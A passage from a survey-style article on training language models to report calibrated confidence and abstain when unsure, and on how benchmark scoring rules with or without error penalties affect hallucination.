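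In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from ByteDance and two universities, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer only if its chance of being right is at least t, a threshold the user sets. They call this goal behavioural calibration. The same model is meant to serve both a pharmacist and someone playing a quiz, who needs a lower threshold.

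The researchers first put a random threshold t in each training prompt and used the matching ternary reward, with an error penalty of t/(1 − t). The model learned to abstain more often, but how often it abstained depended little on the threshold. It abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

They then had the model always answer and state a confidence q. A simple rule shows the answer if q is at least t and abstains otherwise, so a user can change the threshold without retraining the model. To train for every threshold at once, they rescaled the ternary reward so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. This leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

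q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

where the first term comes from thresholds at which the rule shows the answer, and the second from those at which it abstains. A wrong answer earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². These are exactly RLCR's rewards. RLCR can therefore be understood as training a model for users with every possible tolerance for error, all weighted equally.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds, which leads to a logarithmic reward. They restricted confidence to a range just inside 0 and 1, which keeps the penalties finite and avoids the earlier failure. With limits of 1% and 99%, for example, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would receive about 0.17 on average if the model reported that chance honestly, while an answer certain to be wrong would receive 0 at the lowest confidence.

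After training on mathematics with the reward that matches RLCR's, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 39.5% of BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, compared with 36.1% after training with a binary reward. Its confidence distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. GPT-5, prompted to state its confidence, solved 68% of the problems but had an AUROC of 0.71. A small model can therefore be much better than a stronger one at recognising its own mistakes, at least on the kind of problem it trained on.

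### Confidence in the reasoning

The methods so far evaluate only the final answer, even though the reasoning may already contain signs of an error. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. They keep RLCR's reward and add a penalty for any difference between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and a penalty for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

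With the extra penalties, the best confidence to state is no longer exactly the true probability of being right. If each penalty counted as much as the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 40% confidence. This downward shift can help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it could make a well-calibrated model too cautious. In Lee and Lee's tests on unfamiliar questions, using only the penalty for wrong answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while using only the penalty for correct answers gave 0.21.

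Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, look for those signs while the model is still reasoning. Their method, RLCM, stops a response at several points and makes the model answer several times from each. The share of correct answers shows how promising the reasoning is at that point. A probe reads the model's internal state and predicts that share. The model's reward then includes a small bonus:

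bonus = 0.1 × (average probe confidence at promising points − average at the other points)

A point is promising if at least half of the answers from it are correct. If the probe's confidence averages 85% at those points and 40% at the others, the bonus is 0.045. Like CAPO, which trains token probabilities, the bonus rewards a gap in confidence between good and bad reasoning rather than exact numbers. On its own, it would push confidence towards 0% and 100%. The probe is also trained separately with a logarithmic score, which keeps its confidence meaningful. That score is safe here because the probe cannot change the model's answer to avoid a penalty.

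On five sets of mathematics problems, RLCM was 61.8% accurate, and GRPO with only a reward for correctness was 62.1% accurate. RLCM's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.091, compared with 0.130 for GRPO. The model's ECE was 0.101 before reinforcement learning, so most of RLCM's advantage came from avoiding the increase that GRPO caused. Checking intermediate points mattered more than the form of the bonus. On AIME 2024, a Brier penalty applied only at the end gave an ECE of 0.224, the same penalty applied at intermediate points gave 0.064, and RLCM's bonus gave 0.061.

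### How much accuracy does it cost?

The papers that introduced the newer methods all tested RLCR as a baseline. Wu and colleagues, who built on Damani and colleagues' work, trained a model with an equivalent reward. The table gives average accuracy on questions similar to those in training.

| Researchers and model | Binary reward | RLCR's reward | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | |
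| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 36.1% | 39.5% | |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% (DCPO) |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% (DCPO) |
| Wang and colleagues, R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 62.1% | 61.0% | 61.8% (RLCM) |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% (RL-ARC) |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% (RL-ARC) |
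| Lee and Lee, R1-distilled Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% (RL-ARC) |

The accuracy loss from RLCR's reward ranges from none to more than seven points. The reported loss tends to be smaller in papers that propose the reward than in papers that propose an alternative, possibly because researchers tune their own methods more carefully than their baselines. The reward's weak incentive on questions where the model's confidence is low could also explain some of the loss, since several of the later tests include very hard problems, but none of these studies isolated that effect.

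DCPO's results are the best evidence that a model can learn to state its confidence without losing accuracy, although they were also reported by the method's own developers. The clearest exception is Lee and Lee's distilled Llama, which lost almost three points of accuracy even with RL-ARC.

### Unfamiliar questions

Calibration worsens more than accuracy when the questions are unfamiliar. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the unfamiliar sets. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one unfamiliar question, the model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right.

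An average can also hide coincidental matches between confidence and accuracy. The stated confidence of the model trained with a binary reward was between 85% and 100% on every test. The model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because its accuracy there, like that of every other method, happened to be about 90%.

A model's ECE on unfamiliar questions can fall even though its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In Lee and Lee's tests, RL-ARC cut Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on these questions to 0.16, compared with 0.50 under the binary reward. But its AUROC was only 0.54, the same as RLCR's and barely better than chance. The model had mostly become less confident overall. RL-ARC did better with Qwen3-8B, where its AUROC reached 0.69.

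Wu and colleagues tested their small mathematics model on the factual questions in SimpleQA. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which is evidence that some of the skill transferred. The model's calibration error was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45, and they describe its calibration as comparable to that of leading models. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 implies that its confidence averaged about 50%, and a user who relied on it would still trust far too many wrong answers.

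Calibration learned in one domain can fail almost completely to transfer to another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model trained with RLCR on mathematics answered 37.6% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.562, which implies an average confidence of about 94%. RLCM, which uses a probe to estimate confidence, had an ECE of 0.102 on the same questions. A similar probe on the model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.110, so nearly all of RLCM's advantage over RLCR came from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

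### Long answers with many claims

A pharmacist who gets one confidence score for a whole answer cannot tell which sentence to check. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model to give a confidence score for each step of its solution. They had labels only for the final answer, so they combined the step scores into one score and applied the same reward to it.

Taking the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence forces the model to identify at least one weak step in a solution it rates as likely to be wrong. Multiplying the confidences accounts for the need to get every step right, but it can give a reasonable result even if every step is overconfident. For example, ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, which is reasonable for a solution likely to be wrong. Multiplication also assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to occur together.

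| Step-level results on BeyondAIME | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Trained with the product | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Trained with the minimum | 0.79 | 0.26 |

GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct, so these results depend on its judgement. The calibration error is still large. The method also needs a final answer that a program can check, which a summary of a patient's history doesn't have. Each claim in the summary can be right or wrong independently, so the method would need feedback on each one.

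A value predictor has a different problem when used to score each step. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the final reward, and Wu and colleagues used its prediction as a measure of confidence. The prediction at the end of a solution was very well calibrated on BeyondAIME. But within a solution, the prediction fell when the model identified a contradiction, which could be long after the mistake that caused it. The critic was estimating whether the model would eventually succeed, so its value did not show which step was wrong.

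### Tasks without a checker

RLCR and its successors all require a label for whether each answer was correct. For tasks with no answer key, a judge model can supply an estimate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a model with a judge whose estimates they had calibrated. The judge has about 26 billion parameters and comes from their company, FuturixAI. It estimates the probability that a response's final answer is correct, using the problem and the response but no reference answer.

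The researchers ask the judge the question with "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and average the results, because a judge may favour whichever option comes first. They then adjust the probability with two numbers, which they fitted once on 1,024 labelled answers from other models:

reward = σ(a × ln[p/(1 − p)] + b)

Here p is the averaged probability, and σ turns the adjusted log-odds back into a probability. The parameter a stretches or compresses the judge's confidence, and b shifts it up or down.

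They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics and changed only the reward. These are the results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key. Its calibration error on the trained model's answers was 0.074, about half the ordinary judge's 0.141, and its scores showed no sign of becoming more inflated as training continued. But the difference in accuracy between the two judges was small enough to be due to chance. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a judge that inflates the scores of all answers to a question equally does no harm, and ranking those answers well matters more than giving them the right probabilities.

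The judge was weaker on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. They also gave partial credit for sound steps before the first error. Correct answers then earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than an answer key would give. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key, though this difference too could be chance.

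The researchers could check the judge against known answers in mathematics, but this did not test the method in a subject that lacks a checker. They ran each version once, and the judge was far larger than the model it taught. On computer programs, which the judge read without running, it was right only 74% of the time when its raw probability was above 90%. Fitting the adjustment on 100 labelled programs lowered its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, so even this approach works better with some verified answers from the same task.

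The experiment also trained the model only to answer correctly, not to state its confidence. A developer could replace the outcome in RLCR's reward with the judge's probability. The model would then earn the most reward by stating the judge's average probability for such answers, including any error in it. On the hard problems, a model that learned this perfectly would state 28% confidence on average but be right 17% of the time.

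## Would different benchmark scoring lead to more reliable models?

If benchmark scores shape models, as Kalai and colleagues argue, better scoring could make models more reliable without a new training method. In June 2025, they checked how four influential leaderboards score answers. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests, while SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) use their own. Of the ten tests used across the four leaderboards, nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

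The exception, WildBench, is barely better. A language model grades replies to real chat requests on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with an invented fact.

Tests for hallucination already exist, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that even a good one has little effect when hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, described an ideal model as one that skips questions it is unsure about, yet the headline figure for SimpleQA is often plain accuracy. HLE reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but a model can score well on calibration while inventing its answers.

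The survey counts scoring rules. It can't show how much weight developers give each test when they choose between versions of a model.

### Telling the model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing questions, penalising errors and stating the penalty in the prompt, an approach they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer loses one point, the prompt includes that penalty and an instruction to abstain when the model is less than 50% likely to be correct. With no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

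In their own experiment, they stated a reward for abstaining instead, because they consider it simpler to understand. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and an error scores 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is the familiar ternary scoring. Giving 75% credit for abstaining is therefore equivalent to deducting three points for an error.

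The experiment tested whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user sees the first answer. Otherwise, the user sees "I don't know". Four models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

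| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty of 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

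The first two columns imply that the safeguard removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers per hundred questions, along with 7 correct ones. Accuracy reflects only the 7 lost correct answers, so the safeguard lowers the score. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the safeguard raises the score instead, even when the models are not told about the penalty. By the same calculation, a penalty of slightly more than half a point would have been enough for all four models.

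Telling a model how it will be scored has two further effects. It lets the model abstain on its own, which raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. It also stops the safeguard from lowering accuracy when errors carry no penalty, because the safeguard in this experiment then doesn't abstain at all. Instead, the model picks the better of its two answers, so GPT-5's rise from 0.50 to 0.51 comes from having a second attempt. To get that result, a developer would need a system that reads the scoring rule and changes its procedure accordingly.

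At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were correct, although the prompt had set 75% as the threshold for answering. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were correct. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the score alone doesn't distinguish a model that overestimated its chances from one that failed to apply the threshold.

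### Do models act on a stated penalty?

Mohamadi and colleagues tested prompts before turning to training, and saw far less response. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions with a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, or with no penalty. When they stated a penalty, they also set the score for "I don't know" at zero and asked for the answer that would maximise the expected reward. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions, although 6% to 36% of the answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model that got only 6% wrong would lose an average of about five points per question.

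Abstention also stayed near zero on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The models solved 85–96% of them, so answering was usually the right choice at a penalty of 1. One problem about two people's salaries left it unclear how much one of the salaries had risen. DeepSeek-V3's response included a discussion of this ambiguity and the five-point penalty, and a statement that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but its final answer was $99,076.92. The test marked that wrong, although it is exactly the total if both salaries rose by 40%. In the paper's contrasting example, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on a problem with a straightforward answer (7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens).

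Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override what training has taught, but their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, don't entirely fit that conclusion. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from zero to 100, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8% and DeepSeek-V3's from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models responded to the penalty, though they still abstained too little, since a penalty of 100 calls for 99% confidence before answering.

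Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested newer models with penalties of up to 100 points and found that abstention rates barely changed. They also asked the models to state their confidence, which helps to distinguish a bad estimate from a bad decision. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini answered or abstained in line with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

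The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low. GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Always abstaining would have scored 0, so the model's confidence estimates were also bad. They averaged 67%, with a calibration error of 0.58.

In their April 2026 study of when models should decline factual questions, Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to stated payoffs. Removing the payoffs from their full prompt raised the share of questions it answered from 56% to 76%, and the error rate among those answers from 36% to 43%. But when they varied the size of each payoff, the model's responses changed in ways that had little relation to what the payoffs implied. The fourth column gives the confidence, calculated from the payoffs, above which answering has a higher expected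 payoff than declining.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold had no visible effect on GPT-5 mini, but raising the reward for abstaining a hundredfold had a large one. With that reward the model should never have answered, yet it still gave about two-thirds as many correct answers as before. It seems to have used the reward as a cue for how cautious to be, without calculating which choice would score higher.

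### Tasks, wording or models?

Differences between models can't fully explain this disagreement, because there is evidence for both sides from the same model. GPT-5 mini barely responded to penalties on HLE, responded to some payoffs on questions about little-known facts, and nearly stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would count.

How often a model abstains clearly depends on the task. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same multiple-choice format for medicine and graduate-level science, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. GPT-4o never chose that option in medicine but chose it for a fifth of the science questions under the highest penalty. Difficulty may be part of the reason, since the models were right much less often on the science questions. It is not the full explanation, because HLE is harder still and the models in Wang and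 colleagues' test kept answering.

The evidence on wording is just as strong, though it comes from smaller models. In Moon's experiments, described earlier, one line about the format of the reply affected abstention far more than the stated threshold did. Without that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and varied both the penalty and the instruction about abstaining. Moon reports that the instruction mattered more than the penalty, but the comparison is not quite fair because the penalties were small. A correct answer earned four points and a wrong one lost between half a point and two, so the confidence needed to justify answering rose only from 11% to 33%. A model that hadn't detected the missing option therefore had little reason to abstain.

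Prompt wording may also explain some of the gap between Kalai and colleagues' results and the others. Kalai and colleagues' prompt gives the model the threshold, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues' prompt gives the payoffs, from which the model must derive the threshold. Stating a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors is a less likely cause, since a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that the two versions perform similarly.

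Even a model that understands the rule may not apply it to its own answers. Moon showed models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. Most of the small models barely used the threshold. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better. But in the main test, where they had to estimate that probability themselves, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

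### Objections to open rubrics

Few people tell a chatbot how many points they will deduct for an error, and Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated scoring rule are closer to everyday use. They suggest that a test could also set a hidden scoring rule for each question, to see whether a model can judge the stakes. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. This approach would require putting numbers on those harms, which Kalai and colleagues admit is difficult.

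Any single penalty also suits only some users. The net score makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, far too low a threshold for the pharmacist's doses. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models avoid the problem by ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) responded to the original paper by arguing that the companies' tests don't measure what matters in a newsroom.

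Kalai and colleagues propose testing each model with several penalties for wrong answers and checking whether it adjusts. This suits the variety of uses better, but it gives up the single ranking that makes leaderboards popular. Even with one penalty, the ranking can depend on whether the prompt states it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Grok 4 when the models were not told that a wrong answer would lose a point, despite being 12 points less accurate than either. Both overtook it when the prompt stated the penalty.

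A more serious worry is that developers will train models to be careful only when a prompt mentions scoring. Moon showed how this could happen by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on trivia questions, some with a stated threshold of 50% or 90% and some with no scoring rule. The training examples without a rule always gave an answer. Afterwards the model abstained on nearly every question with a 90% threshold, but its abstention rate on prompts without a rule fell by almost 7 points.

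The caution the model did learn was fragile. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold. It should have answered more at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, but it answered only 17%. At 75%, it answered about 1%. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the model answered more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request made it answer almost everything.

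These results come from one small model and one training recipe, and the same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Still, they show that a high score under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary prompts. Kalai and colleagues treat the difference between the two settings as an advantage, since students also guess more in exams than in daily life. That comparison holds only if the model is careful by default, which an open rubric doesn't test. Running the same questions with and without the rubric, and penalising errors both times, would test both settings. Kalai and colleagues do this in a table for a penalty of one point.

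### Have benchmarks and developers changed?

The experiment with the safeguard shows which systems a new score would favour, but not whether developers would adopt it. A company whose model leads on accuracy has an obvious reason not to. Kalai and colleagues argue that open rubrics make adoption easier, because a model can still guess, and so keep its accuracy, when the prompt specifies no penalty for errors.

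A few signs of change had appeared by late 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, used the net score, as does AA-Omniscience. The net score penalises errors, and this part of the proposal made the safeguard worthwhile in the experiment. Telling the model about the penalty is a separate step, which Kalai and colleagues suggest a developer could add when using the net score, for example.

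Other tests count abstentions without charging for errors. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of an open library of ready-made tests, reports the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, accuracy when answering, and an F-score. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when answering. If c is the share of questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, it simplifies to

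F = 2c/(1 + a)

Answering one more question raises F if the chance of being correct is above c/(1 + a), which is half the current F-score. This threshold cannot exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models. On Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA figures, GPT-5 mini would have an F-score of 0.23 and o4-mini 0.21, so F, unlike accuracy, ranks the more cautious model higher. But GPT-5 mini could still raise its score by guessing whenever it had more than a 12% chance of being right.
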